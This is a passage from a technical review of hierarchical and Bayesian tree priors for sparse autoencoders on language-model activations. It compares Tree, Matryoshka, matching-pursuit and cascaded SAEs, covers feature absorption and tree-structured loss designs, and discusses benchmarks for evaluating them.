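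Shin and colleagues attribute the nCRP model's problems to its internal nodes and its use of one fixed variance for all clusters. In a plot of the Reuters codes, the nCRP model's internal nodes had collapsed near the centre. Their model separated the branches more clearly. However, a simpler version of it, in which all data points shared one distribution over levels, tended to put too much data in the leaves. Leaves have small variances, so they assign high density to nearby codes and gain still more data.

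The best score on CIFAR-100 was only 0.23, and the tree sorted the images largely by colour. This model also depends on hand-set rules for adding, removing and merging nodes. Each data point still comes from a single node, so it can't combine features from several branches.

### Dirichlet process priors in 2026

*VampPrior Unleashed* (Stirn, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2026) starts from a VAE whose prior is a mixture of the encoder's outputs. The model learns a set of artificial inputs, and the encoder turns each into one Gaussian component. The same network therefore sets the width of both the components and the distributions for real data. These requirements conflict, because the components should be wide enough to cover the data, while the distributions for individual inputs should be narrow enough for accurate reconstruction.

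Giving each component its own covariance removes the conflict. On two sets of small images, this raised the estimated log likelihood by up to 3.6 nats per image. Stirn and colleagues then replaced the equal component weights with stick-breaking weights from a Dirichlet process. In an artificial example with three clusters, the model with equal weights used all 40 available components, while the Dirichlet process version used three.

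The number of components still depended heavily on the concentration parameter $\alpha$. The table shows one of the image experiments, with 60,000 training images and a cap of 100 components, next to the average number of groups under a CRP prior.

| $\alpha$ | Components in use | Expected groups under the CRP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 11.6 |
| 2 | 40.6 | 21 |
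| 10 | 99.2 | 88 |

Stirn and colleagues present the Dirichlet process as a way to match a tuned model without tuning. It avoids fixing the number of clusters directly, but changing $\alpha$ here moved that number from 1 to 99. The cluster counts stayed within about a factor of two of the prior's expected values, so the data seem to have had only a moderate influence. Learning $\alpha$ might help, though the image experiments used hand-set values.

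Stirn and colleagues also tested the method on gene activity in single cells, replacing only the normal prior in scVI, a widely used VAE for such data. The estimated log likelihood rose on five of six large collections, by as much as 5.6 nats per cell. An overall score for preserving cell types and removing differences between batches improved on all six, although on one it rose only from 0.538 to 0.540.

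A Dirichlet process is supposed to leave surplus components unused, whereas a VAE with a normal prior can lose latents needed to model the data. Surplus components and lost latents may be hard to tell apart in a language model, where many real features are rare. This Dirichlet process prior also doesn't arrange its components in a tree. Stirn and colleagues suggest extending it to a hierarchical Dirichlet process, but that would only share components between groups of data, such as patients.

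## How well do autoencoders with built-in trees do?

Several groups have built a hierarchy directly into an SAE, with no prior or posterior. A Bayesian tree would have to beat these methods to be worth its extra computation. Much of this work builds on evidence that language models already represent concepts hierarchically, but that evidence supports a tree less strongly than it seems to.

### Do language models represent a tree?

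Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that links English words to more general ones. They estimated a vector for each concept in Gemma and LLaMA-3 from the model's unembeddings, the vectors it uses to score each possible next token. Their theory predicts that a parent's vector is at right angles to whatever the child adds to it. In a talk on the paper, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) gave the example

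$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \perp \ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}}$$

and showed that the pattern holds approximately across WordNet in Gemma. The "Lily" example has the same structure, with $u$ for female names and an orthogonal $v$ for the name itself.

However, meaningless categories pass similar tests. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* applied the same code to lists of emotions and to five categories of random words. The random categories were orthogonal, and so were joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues conclude in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the orthogonality holds trivially in high-dimensional spaces. In Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02.

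Shared words can produce the parent-child pattern too. Suppose every word has an independent random unit vector, the parent's vector is the average over $N$ words, and the child's is the average over some of those same words. The parent's expected inner product with the child is $1/N$, the same as with itself. The difference between child and parent is therefore orthogonal to the parent on average, whatever the words mean. A randomly chosen parent would fail this test because it shares no words with the child, so comparing real parents with shuffled ones doesn't rule out shared words as the cause.

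Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a simpler explanation for the geometry. Words that are close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. Nava and Wyart showed that this alone makes the main directions of variation in word vectors separate broad branches first, then finer ones. In a seven-word tree, their fitted formula gives the split between plants and animals an eigenvalue of about 2.7, and the splits between flower and tree and between bird and fish 1.8 each. Gemma's unembeddings followed the predicted pattern much better than shuffled words did across many 15-word trees.

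This is encouraging for prefix losses, which favour directions that explain more variance. But a word in WordNet can have several parents, so WordNet is not a tree. Nava and Wyart kept only the parent on the longest path from the root and excluded words with several meanings.

SAEs usually work on intermediate layers, which Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) examined in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They trained linear maps from a child concept's representation to its parent's on some branches of a hierarchy and tested them on others. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method identified the right parent 75% of the time, averaged over five subject areas. Replacing one parent's direction with another's changed the model's preferred answer 56% of the time, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same size.

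In Qwen3 14B, the method found the right parent for 80% of organisms, but changing the direction worked only 12% of the time. A hierarchy that we can read from activations may therefore have little influence on the model's output. The researchers also used only data in which every concept has one parent, so we can't tell from their results whether a tree fits better than a more general graph.

### A small autoencoder under each latent

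The two-level SAE in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* has a top level of general latents, each with its own small autoencoder for more specific cases. It processes an activation $x$ as follows:

1. The top level selects its 32 most active latents.
2. For each of these, a matrix $V_j$ maps $x$ to a space of 4 or 8 dimensions.
3. A small autoencoder $s_j$ with 16 or 64 sublatents keeps only the strongest one.
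4. A matrix $U_j$ maps the result back to the original space, and the model adds everything up.

The reconstruction is

$$\hat{x}=\sum_{j\in\text{top }32}\big(z_j d_j+U_j\,s_j(V_jx)\big)$$

The loss also includes the error of the top level alone, weighted by 0.1, which makes it a prefix loss with one short prefix.

The design removes one incentive for absorption. In a TopK SAE, using a single latent to represent both "female name" and "Lily" frees a slot for another latent. In the tree design, a "Lily" sublatent takes no top-level slot and can fire only if "female name" does. Absorption between two top-level latents is still possible.

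Sublatents also add little computation. With about 16,000 top-level latents and 16 sublatents each, the dictionary gains 262,000 sublatents, but the number of multiplications per token rises by less than 2%, because only 32 of the small autoencoders run.

The researchers trained the model on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, using Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed activations better than a TopK SAE, and a version with 64 sublatents matched a TopK SAE that needed four times the computation. However, it can have 64 latents active per token, compared with 32 for the baseline, so some of the improvement may come from a higher L0. It also had less absorption on first-letter spelling, and its absorption grew more slowly as the dictionary got wider.

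Another test compared the eight strongest latents for the same sentence in two languages. The English and French sets differed by an average of 8.4 latents out of a possible 16, compared with 9.8 for the TopK SAE. The paper doesn't compare the model with a Matryoshka SAE, so it is unclear whether the sublatents are better than Matryoshka prefixes.

Allowing only one active sublatent at a time suits mutually exclusive categories, such as dog breeds, but is a worse fit for some of the learned groups. For example, one top-level latent for airports has sublatents for US airports, for the word "airport" and for airport size. All three could apply to the word "airport" in a sentence about a large US airport.

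### Picking latents one after another

A matching-pursuit SAE has no fixed groups. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replaced the encoder with a procedure that repeatedly looks for the latent that best matches what is still unexplained. It starts with the residual $r$ equal to the activation minus the offset, and all latents at zero. With decoder directions of length one, each step is

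$$j=\arg\max_i d_i^\top r,\qquad z_j\leftarrow z_j+d_j^\top r,\qquad r\leftarrow r-(d_j^\top r)\,d_j$$

After each step, the residual is orthogonal to the latent just chosen. If the parent is chosen first, the next step can search the residual for the child, which fits the geometry that Park and colleagues proposed. No step increases the error, so the user can choose the number of active latents after training.

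Costa and colleagues tested the matching-pursuit SAE on a version of Bussmann and colleagues' artificial data, in which three of the 11 top-level features have three children each. As before, standard SAEs absorbed the parent features, and a Matryoshka SAE kept the hierarchy but gave siblings negative components along each other. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the hierarchy and the relations between siblings, as long as features on the same level were not too similar.

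This SAE explained more variance than the other SAEs at the same L0 on four vision models, with 25 latents per activation dimension. The paper presents it as a tool for studying features that standard SAEs miss, not as a generally better design.

The procedure picks the strongest match, though, so a strong child can come before its parent, as in a Matryoshka SAE. It can also favour absorption. Suppose the dictionary has latents for $u$ and $v$ as well as an absorbing latent for $(u+v)/\sqrt2$. On a "Lily" activation, $u+v$, the first two each have an inner product of 1 and the absorbing latent has 1.41, so the procedure picks the absorbing latent, which leaves a residual of zero.

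This may be why the method did poorly on a language model. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) trained matching-pursuit SAEs on GPT-2 small. They had the best reconstruction of all the designs tested, but did significantly worse than ordinary TopK SAEs on absorption and feature splitting.

### Assigning parents during training

Cao and colleagues' own design is the closest of these methods to a learned tree. It divides the latents into layers, and every latent has exactly one parent, which is either a latent in an earlier layer or an artificial root that is always on. If $f_c$ is the encoder's value for a child and $p$ is its parent, the final value is

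$$f_c^* = \begin{cases} f_c & \text{if } f_p^*>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The loss is the same as for a Matryoshka SAE with a prefix ending after each layer. The new parts are the rule that switches children off and the procedure that assigns them to parents.

That procedure runs every 3,000 training steps at first and less often later. For each possible parent, it adds up the reconstruction error on all tokens where the parent fires. It then assigns children one at a time, always to the parent with the most error per child. For example, if there are four children and three parents with total errors of 12, 5 and 2, the first parent gets three children (an error of 4 per child), the second gets one, and the third gets none.

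The number of children is thus roughly proportional to the total error, which tends to be larger for parents that fire often. If one parent fires ten times as often as another with the same average error, it gets about ten times as many children. Under a nested Chinese restaurant process with $\alpha=1$, ten times as many visits add only about 2.3 children on average. The Tree SAE's rule keeps latents active, but a common feature doesn't necessarily have more subtypes than a rare one.

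### When is one latent really a parent?

Researchers often call one latent the parent of another if it fires on nearly all the tokens the other fires on. Cao and colleagues show that this isn't enough to establish that the two latents are related in meaning. In one of their SAEs, a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" also fired weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for political parties counted as its child. Another latent fired on about 20% of tokens without any clear meaning, so it counted as the parent of many unrelated latents.

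They therefore add a reconstruction test. They train a linear classifier to detect the tokens where the child fires, and use its weights as the true direction $d_c^*$ of the child concept. If $d_p$ and $d_c$ are the decoder directions of the parent and child, the score is

$$\min\big(d_c^{*\top}d_c,\; d_c^{*\top}d_p\big)$$

with all vectors of length one. If the true direction for "Lily" is $(u+v)/\sqrt2$, the latents for $u$ and $v$ both have a similarity of 0.71 to it, so the pair scores 0.71. A parent at right angles to both would score 0.

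The test doesn't detect absorption. An absorbing "Lily" latent has a similarity of 1 to the true direction, and the female-name latent still has 0.71, so the score stays the same. Only the activation criterion shows that the female-name latent no longer fires on "Lily". Cao and colleagues require both conditions.

The main experiments used SAEs with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 5 of GPT-2 small with 500 million tokens. The evaluation sampled 100 parents from each SAE and counted a parent-child pair as hierarchical if both latents were among the five that best matched the child's true direction. The Tree SAE had substantially more such pairs than the Matryoshka SAE, partly because the Tree SAE's training method was designed to satisfy the same condition.

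The Tree SAE did better than the other autoencoder on absorption and feature splitting with about 6,000 latents, but the difference mostly disappeared with 49,000. It also reconstructed activations better than both the Matryoshka and TopK SAEs, which is surprising for a model with extra restrictions on which latents can fire. The main drawback is that many of its latents die, or stop firing altogether. Some of the assigned pairs also fail the reconstruction test.

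For larger dictionaries, then, the advantage over a Matryoshka SAE is the explicit tree and better reconstruction, rather than less absorption.

### Grouping the dictionary

In *SAE++*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for parents in the dictionary instead of the activations. They train an ordinary SAE on activations from models that process both images and text, and a second SAE on the first one's decoder directions. Latents for "truck" and "jeep", for example, can share a second-level latent for vehicles. The two SAEs train together, so the second also influences the directions the first learns.

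If feature splitting gives the first SAE separate latents for $u+v$ ("Lily") and $u+w$ ("Sue"), the second SAE can recover their shared part $u$. But if the first SAE correctly represents the features as $u$, $v$ and $w$, the directions for the two names have nothing in common. The method therefore seems to work best when general features are mixed into specific latents. The usual tests for absorption don't apply to second-level latents, because these latents don't fire directly on tokens or images.

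To measure how coherent a group is, Zhao and colleagues represent each first-level latent by an average embedding of the images it fires on. A group's score is the average cosine similarity between its members. The table gives the mean over groups for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Model | Matryoshka SAE | Cascaded SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.69 | 0.78 |
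| LLaVA 1.5 13B | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The cascaded SAE had the highest mean in all 12 combinations of model and image collection. But ordinary hierarchical clustering of the decoder directions scored 0.70 for Qwen3-VL on ImageNet, well above the Matryoshka SAE.

The score also rewards duplicates, so it penalises the differences between children that a useful hierarchy needs. The median group for Qwen3-VL on ImageNet scored 0.9999, so its latents fire on images with almost identical average embeddings. These latents could be several copies of one concept instead of a general concept with distinct subtypes.

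A steering test gives better evidence that the groups are useful. The researchers tried to make Qwen3-VL mention a concept by increasing all the latents in a group. According to AI judges, this worked 71% of the time, compared with 60% for the best single latent and 41% for a matching group from a Matryoshka SAE. Removing a concept was harder, with success rates of 40%, 34% and 24% for the same three methods.

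### Features with two parents

All four methods leave important choices about the hierarchy to the user.

| Method | Main choices made before training | Parents per latent |
|---|---|---|
| Two-level SAE | Number of top-level latents, sublatents for each, subspace dimensions, active latents | One |
| Matching-pursuit SAE | Dictionary size, maximum number of steps | None assigned |
| Tree SAE | Number of layers, latents and active latents in each layer | One |
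| Cascaded SAE | Number of levels, size of each dictionary, penalty weights | One in the experiments |

Cao and colleagues used two layers of 6,144 and 18,432 latents in one version and four layers of 1,536, 3,072, 9,216 and 10,752 in another. They set the number of active latents in each layer to match a trained Matryoshka SAE. The Tree SAE does learn how many children each parent has, which the two-level SAE cannot do.

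Each latent in a Tree SAE has only one parent, so the tree doesn't protect its links to other, more general features. If "Lily" is below "female word", the "female word" latent has to be on whenever the "Lily" latent is, but the "name" latent can be off. The "Lily" latent could still absorb the direction for names, unless "name" is in an earlier layer and the loss on that layer prevents it. If "Lily" were directly below the root, neither link would be protected.

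The two-level SAE could have one "Lily" sublatent under each parent, but it would then represent the same feature twice. In the cascaded SAE, a decoder direction can be a sum of several second-level directions, so a latent could have two parents. But Zhao and colleagues assign each latent to a single group when they evaluate the hierarchy.

One could extend the Tree SAE's rule so that a child requires two active parents, but the search would become much larger. With 1,536 latents in the first layer, the number of candidates for each child would grow from 1,536 single parents to about 1.2 million pairs.

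### Would a posterior help?

A Bayesian tree could learn how many nodes the data support. A nonparametric prior would let surplus nodes stay empty, though it could also create spurious ones. Dead latents in the Tree SAE are roughly comparable to empty nodes, but the method treats them as wasted capacity and tries to revive them. Halfway through training, it moves any that are still dead to the root so that they can fire freely.

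A posterior would also show how certain each link is. The Tree SAE reassigns only latents that have not fired for 10 million tokens, so a latent that fires regularly keeps its parent even if another would be better. The finished tree doesn't record whether the second-best parent was much worse or almost as good. Separate SAE training runs often learn different latents, so some of these links are probably unreliable.

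It is still unclear whether this matters in practice. The main experiments in these four papers don't compare a learned number of nodes with a well-chosen fixed one, or check whether separate runs find the same tree. The steering experiment would be a good place to test whether knowing the uncertainty helps. If the "truck" latent has a 95% probability of belonging to the vehicle group and another latent has 55%, one could steer with only the "truck" latent and see whether the results improve.

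## How could a tree prior be fitted to a large model's activations?

There are at least three ways to combine a tree prior with a large model's activations. Researchers have tried parts of each, but no one seems to have published results from fitting a nested Chinese restaurant process (nCRP) or a hierarchical Indian buffet process to a language model's activations.

| Design | Already tried | Still a proposal |
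|---|---|---|
| Arrange the latents of a trained SAE in a tree | Grouping latents by non-Bayesian methods | A tree prior over the latents |
| Treat each document as a bag of active latents | Flat topic models | The nested hierarchical Dirichlet process (nHDP) |
| Put the tree prior in the SAE loss | Switching children off with their parents; penalties for a tree fixed in advance | Penalties based on learned conditional probabilities |

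### Arranging the latents of a trained SAE

The simplest design is to fit a tree to an unmodified SAE after training, using either the decoder directions or the record of which latents fire together. The two kinds of data require different priors. *Bayesian Nonparametric Factor Analysis via Marginalized Dirichlet Process Column Clustering* (2026) points out that an Indian buffet process (IBP) prior on which latents fire cannot be used to detect that two nearly identical decoder directions are redundant. A Chinese restaurant process prior on the directions can group them together.

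A tree prior could be fitted to the latents' directions, with each latent as a data point. The tree-structured stick-breaking prior of Adams and colleagues would be a natural choice because it handles continuous vectors. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of points and dimensions, Nakahara's 13-hour fit to images suggests that fitting 65,536 latents from Gemma-2-2B would take about six days on similar hardware. The basic flaw in this approach is that the directions for "Lily" and for female names are orthogonal in a correct dictionary, so they give no evidence that the two latents belong together.

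Firing patterns are more informative. We could give each latent a parent and let its probability of firing depend on whether the parent fires. This raises the log likelihood per token, compared with giving the latent no parent, by the mutual information between whether the latent fires and whether its parent does. The table shows the improvement for a "Lily" latent that fires on 2% of tokens.

| Candidate parent | Fires with "Lily"? | Improvement, in nats per token |
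|---|---|---|
| Female-name latent, on 10% of tokens | Always | 0.048 |
| Meaningless latent, on 20% of tokens | Always | 0.033 |
| Female-name latent after absorption, on 8% of tokens | Never | 0.0017 |

The likelihood is higher for the first candidate than for the second, whereas a rule that checks only whether the parent fires with the child doesn't distinguish them. After absorption, though, the best parent for "Lily" is the meaningless latent. Cao and colleagues found such a latent in one of their SAEs, so the problem is realistic. The main risk of the design is that it carries over the SAE's mistakes and may assign high confidence to a tree based on them.

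The computation is cheap. With 40 active latents, each token has 780 pairs to count, so ten million tokens require 7.8 billion updates.

Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) describe a non-Bayesian precedent, Concept Explorer, in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*. They took 36,864 latents from an SAE for SmolLM2, a small language model, and had another language model write a short description of each from the 16 contexts where it fired most strongly. They arranged these descriptions on maps at several levels of detail. One point on a coarse map expanded into 20 latents for symbols and markers, which separated into programming tokens, placeholders and list separators. The user chooses how many points each level has. The paper includes no quantitative test, and a map of descriptions can group latents that have similar descriptions even if the network uses them differently.

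### Topics made of latents

The second design applies a topic model to latents instead of words. *Model Directions, Not Words* (Zheng, Beltran-Velez et al., 2025) does this with flat topics.

Latents have continuous values, so fitting a topic model to them first requires a rule for turning those values into counts. Zheng and colleagues count a latent on a token only if its value there is above the 80th percentile of its nonzero values, and a document's count for that latent is the number of such tokens. They also use a language model to filter out latents that have unclear meanings or represent low-level grammar. Each topic is then a probability distribution over the remaining latents, and the fitting algorithms for latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) work unchanged.

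LDA treats every count as a separate draw, which works for words, but a latent can fire only once per token. If 100 tokens yield 800 counts and a topic gives one latent a probability of 0.2, the expected number of occurrences of that latent is 160, although the maximum possible is 100. A second version of the model avoids this by using a binomial distribution with the number of tokens as the maximum. The nHDP would need a similar change.

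The experiments used an SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of Gemma-2-9B, and eight document collections ranging from Wikipedia articles to poems. For each document, GPT-4.1 chose which of two models' topics described it better. Topics made of latents beat word-based topics in 42 of 48 comparisons. Their advantage was largest on short comments, poems and creative writing, where it was equivalent to winning about three comparisons in four. A study with 68 people on two of the collections produced similar rankings. Word-based topics sometimes did better, for example on summaries of congressional bills, where precise keywords were more useful than general descriptions of latents.

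On the poems and short comments, few topics resembled those from ordinary LDA, so the latents seem to capture information that word counts miss. The topics were also at least as stable across runs as word-based ones.

To get a tree, we would replace LDA with the nHDP. Latents common across a whole branch should then move towards its top. With an L0 of 40, the 80th-percentile rule leaves about eight counts per token, so before filtering, fitting the tree would take roughly eight times as long as fitting one to the words of the same documents. Running the language model and the SAE would take additional time.

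The main risk is getting a tree of subjects instead of a tree of features. A story about Lily might activate latents for female names, playgrounds and past-tense verbs, and one topic could contain all three. The bag of latents also omits whether two latents fire on the same tokens, which is the most useful evidence that one is the other's parent.

Treating each token as a tiny document would restore that evidence. A data set of 500 million tokens with 40 active latents each has 20 billion entries, fewer than the 28 billion words to which Chen and colleagues fitted hierarchical LDA. However, their model used only one path per document and had 1,722 nodes.

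Each node would still have a direction that researchers can test in the network. Zheng and colleagues add up the decoder directions of a topic's latents, weighted by their probabilities in the topic, and scale the sum to length one. When they pushed activations along a sports topic's direction, the model's continuations of "A text about" changed from local customs at low strength to basketball at high strength.

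### Putting the tree in the SAE loss

The third design changes what the SAE learns, so it's the only one of the three that could prevent absorption. Let $p(k)$ be the parent of latent $k$, and let $s_k$ be 1 if the latent fires and 0 if it doesn't. The root, $s_0$, is always on. If $\pi_k$ is the probability that latent $k$ fires when its parent does, the proposed loss for one token is

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}+\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_{p(k)}\left[s_k\log\frac{1}{\pi_k}+(1-s_k)\log\frac{1}{1-\pi_k}\right]+\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k\frac{(z_k-m_k)^2}{2\tau_k^2}$$

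with the rule that $s_k$ must be 0 if $s_{p(k)}$ is 0. The second term is the tree penalty, which ignores a latent whenever its parent is off. The third term keeps the strength of an active latent near a typical value $m_k$, so that a parent can't satisfy the rule by firing at almost zero. For simplicity, the formula leaves out this term's normalising part, $\log(\tau_k\sqrt{2\pi})$ for each active latent, where $\pi$ is the ordinary constant.

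In a flat tree, every latent hangs directly from the root, so $s_{p(k)}$ is always 1. The tree penalty becomes

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k\log\frac{1-\pi_k}{\pi_k}+\text{constant}$$

If all the probabilities are equal, this is the ordinary L0 penalty, which adds a fixed amount for each active latent. With 40 of 65,536 latents active on average, that amount is 7.4 nats. The L1 penalty would require an exponential prior on the strengths instead.

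The tree also makes weak children easier to represent. *HiPACE* (2026) shows that in a Matryoshka SAE with an L0 penalty of weight $\lambda$, once an early latent represents the parent, a child of strength $\alpha$ is worth adding only if $\alpha^2>\lambda$. The same rule applies here with $\lambda=2\sigma^2\log((1-\pi_k)/\pi_k)$, if we ignore the third term. Under the tree, "Lily" has probability 0.2 given its parent, so its minimum strength is about $1.7\sigma$. Under a flat prior, its probability is 0.02 and the minimum is about $2.8\sigma$.

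Tree penalties were in use before SAEs. In *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding* (2010), Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues arranged a dictionary in a tree specified in advance and used a penalty that adds up, over all nodes, the combined size of each node and its descendants. This penalty took about as much computation as an L1 penalty and improved the reconstruction of image patches. *Structured sparsity through convex optimization* (2011) explains that under such a penalty, a document that uses a topic also uses all of that topic's ancestors.

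But that kind of penalty would still allow some absorption. If we measure size by Euclidean length and keep decoder columns at length one, the penalty on "Lily" is lowest when the female-name latent fires at about 70% of its normal strength.

### Learning the probabilities and the parents

The conditional probabilities can come from running counts. If latent $k$ fired $n_k$ times while its parent fired $n_{p(k)}$ times, a Beta prior with parameters $a$ and $b$ gives the estimate

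$$\pi_k=\frac{a+n_k}{a+b+n_{p(k)}}$$

The prior matters for latents that have become rare. A higher penalty on a latent makes it fire less, which lowers its estimated probability and raises the penalty again. Without the prior, a latent that stopped firing would have an infinite penalty and could never fire again. With $a=1$ and $b=99$, a latent that stays off through 1,000 firings of its parent has a penalty of about 7 nats.

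Choosing each latent's parent requires a separate search, since a gradient step can't move a latent from one branch to another. The algorithm could periodically compare candidate parents using the mutual information described above. It should compute this from the encoder's values before the tree switches any children off. After that, a child never fires without its current parent, so even a bad parent would appear to fit it perfectly.

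The prior over tree shapes would have little influence on this search. Choosing one of 65,536 parents at random adds a penalty of 11 nats, and the right parent for "Lily" offsets that in about 230 tokens. The conditional probabilities would therefore matter far more than whether the tree comes from an nCRP or another process. The dictionary size $K$ acts as a truncation, and surplus latents can stay off.

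### How gradients pass through a switch

A latent fires when its encoder value $a$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$. Moving the threshold slightly usually leaves the switch where it is, so the exact gradient is zero and training gets no information about whether the threshold should move. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which introduced the JumpReLU SAE, solves this with a straight-through estimator. The SAE uses the exact on-off choice to compute its output, but training replaces the derivative with an approximation. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) writes it as

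$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial\theta}:=-\frac{1}{\varepsilon}K\!\left(\frac{a-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small width and the kernel $K(u)$ can be 1 for $u$ between $-1/2$ and $1/2$ and 0 elsewhere. Only tokens close to the threshold contribute. If $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 20 tokens in a batch of 1,000 are inside this window, the average derivative is $-0.2$. Raising the threshold by 0.01 should then switch the latent off on two of the 1,000 tokens, which is what we would expect from 20 tokens spread evenly over a width of 0.1.

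In the tree, a latent's switch is the product of its own on-off value and its parent's switch. By the product rule, a parent's threshold receives a gradient from the parent's own effect on the loss and from the effects of its active descendants. Training can therefore keep a parent on because its child reduces the loss.

The product also creates the main risk, because a child gets no gradient on tokens where its parent is off. If it starts under the wrong parent, it may never learn anything. Cao and colleagues' Tree SAE uses the same hard rule and has many dead latents, and they suggest a softer gate as a possible solution. Such a gate could, for example, multiply the child's value by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the parent, and become sharper during training.

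Sampling the switches at random seems less promising. When Baker and Li added noise to a JumpReLU SAE, the noise pushed encoder values below their thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds. At another noise level, L0 was 30% above its target. A tree would multiply such errors, since a parent that wrongly switches off also switches off all its descendants.

If the gradients work, this design should take only slightly more compute than an ordinary SAE, because looking up 65,536 parents is negligible next to running the encoder. But it gives a single tree and, like an SAE, a single estimate for each token, with no measure of uncertainty. Measuring uncertainty would require several runs, or a sampler over parents with the latents held fixed.

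### Neighbouring tokens depend on each other

All three designs treat their data points as exchangeable. This is usually reasonable for whole documents but clearly wrong for tokens, because consecutive activations come from the same text and the network computes each one partly from those before it.

*Priors in Time* measured this dependence in two language models. The previous 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance in an activation. The estimated number of dimensions that activations occupy also grew steadily with position in the text, but stayed nearly constant in artificial data whose statistics did not change over time. Under a tree prior with fixed probabilities, the expected number of features is the same on the fifth token as on the five-hundredth.

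Treating correlated tokens as independent makes the posterior too concentrated. If the evidence for a parent has a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring tokens, 0.81 between tokens two apart, and so on, then 500 million tokens carry about as much information as 26 million independent ones. A 10-nat advantage for one tree over another, calculated as if the tokens were independent, then shrinks to about half a nat.

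Using one token from each document would remove most of the dependence between tokens, but it would waste most of the computation that produced the activations. It might be better to let a latent's probability depend on whether it was on at the previous token, as well as on its parent. For a latent that is on 1% of the time but stays on from one token to the next half the time, the penalty for continuing would be 0.7 nats instead of 4.6. This would favour latents that remain active throughout a passage.

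Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach for images, with a spatial prior, in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*. They split each image patch's latents into a part that should vary smoothly between neighbouring patches and a part for local details. As with the tree loss, they derived the loss as a MAP estimate and trained an encoder to minimise it. Setting the coupling between patches to zero and dropping the smooth part reduces the method to ordinary sparse coding. The spatial prior improved the recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 artificial settings. On a real vision model, the latents matched concepts better, but the reconstructions lost some fine detail.

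Another method for text, from *Priors in Time*, predicts part of each activation from earlier tokens and applies an SAE to what remains. On Gemma-2-2B, the two parts together explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE. In stories, the predictable part grouped tokens by event, while ordinary SAEs mostly grouped them by word.

One could apply a tree prior only to the part of the activations that can't be predicted from context, since that part should be closer to independent over time. But general features, such as the subject of a passage, may be largely predictable from context, so removing the predictable part could remove the top of the hierarchy.

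### Testing on a planted tree

A fair test should start with data whose correct tree is known. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides artificial activations with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees. Each parent has four children, which can fire only when the parent does and never with each other. The rest have no hierarchy, so they can be used to check whether a method finds parents that don't exist. Training an SAE with 4,096 latents takes 15 to 20 minutes on one modern graphics processor, so it is practical to run many versions.

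The standard data need changes for this purpose. Typical feature strengths range only from 4 to 5, so few children are much stronger than their parents. With four equally common children, a child explains more variance than its parent only if it is more than twice as strong. Some trees should have children three to five times as strong as their parents, because prefix losses will probably perform worst on those trees. Other trees should vary how often the parent occurs alone, because a parent's direction can't be determined from the data if it never occurs alone. A few features should have two parents, which violates the tree prior's assumptions.

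The main scores would be the share of planted parent-child links that a method finds and the share of its links that are correct. SynthSAEBench also measures how closely the decoder directions match the true ones, and how accurately each latent fires, using an F1 score that is 1 if the latent fires on exactly the right tokens. Matryoshka SAEs did best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests, with an F1 of about 0.88, while classifiers trained on the true labels reached 0.97. Matching-pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly, so reconstruction alone would be a misleading criterion.

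These rankings depend on how researchers train the SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used the same benchmark with different training settings and a different similarity score. With 20 active latents, TopK SAEs scored 0.64 and Matryoshka SAEs scored 0.31, the lowest of four designs. Every baseline should therefore get as much tuning as the tree method. The paper recommends comparing new designs with SAEs whose encoder or decoder is frozen at random values, because these can do surprisingly well on standard tests.

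Success on planted trees is only a minimum requirement, since the data obey most of the assumptions built into the tree prior.

### Testing on a language model

The comparison on Gemma-2-2B should use the same L0, dictionary size and training tokens for every method, with at least five random seeds. For the tree loss, adjusting $\sigma$ would bring L0 to the target. Absorption on first-letter spelling is an obvious measure, but it covers only one narrow kind of hierarchy.

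The other tests in SAEBench vary greatly in reliability. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated each test five times on the same SAE and calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Classification from one latent, 113 data sets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
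| Classification from five latents, 113 data sets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Changing one attribute without affecting others (RAVEL) | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Classification from one latent, 5 data sets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using the last two tests. With 500 latents switched off, scores on both fell as training progressed. This result also weakens the earlier evidence, based partly on these tests, that Matryoshka SAEs have better-separated concepts. The first three tests are better choices, though the differences in the table don't account for variation between training runs. When Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs with three seeds each, a different SAE scored best for each seed on many of the tests.

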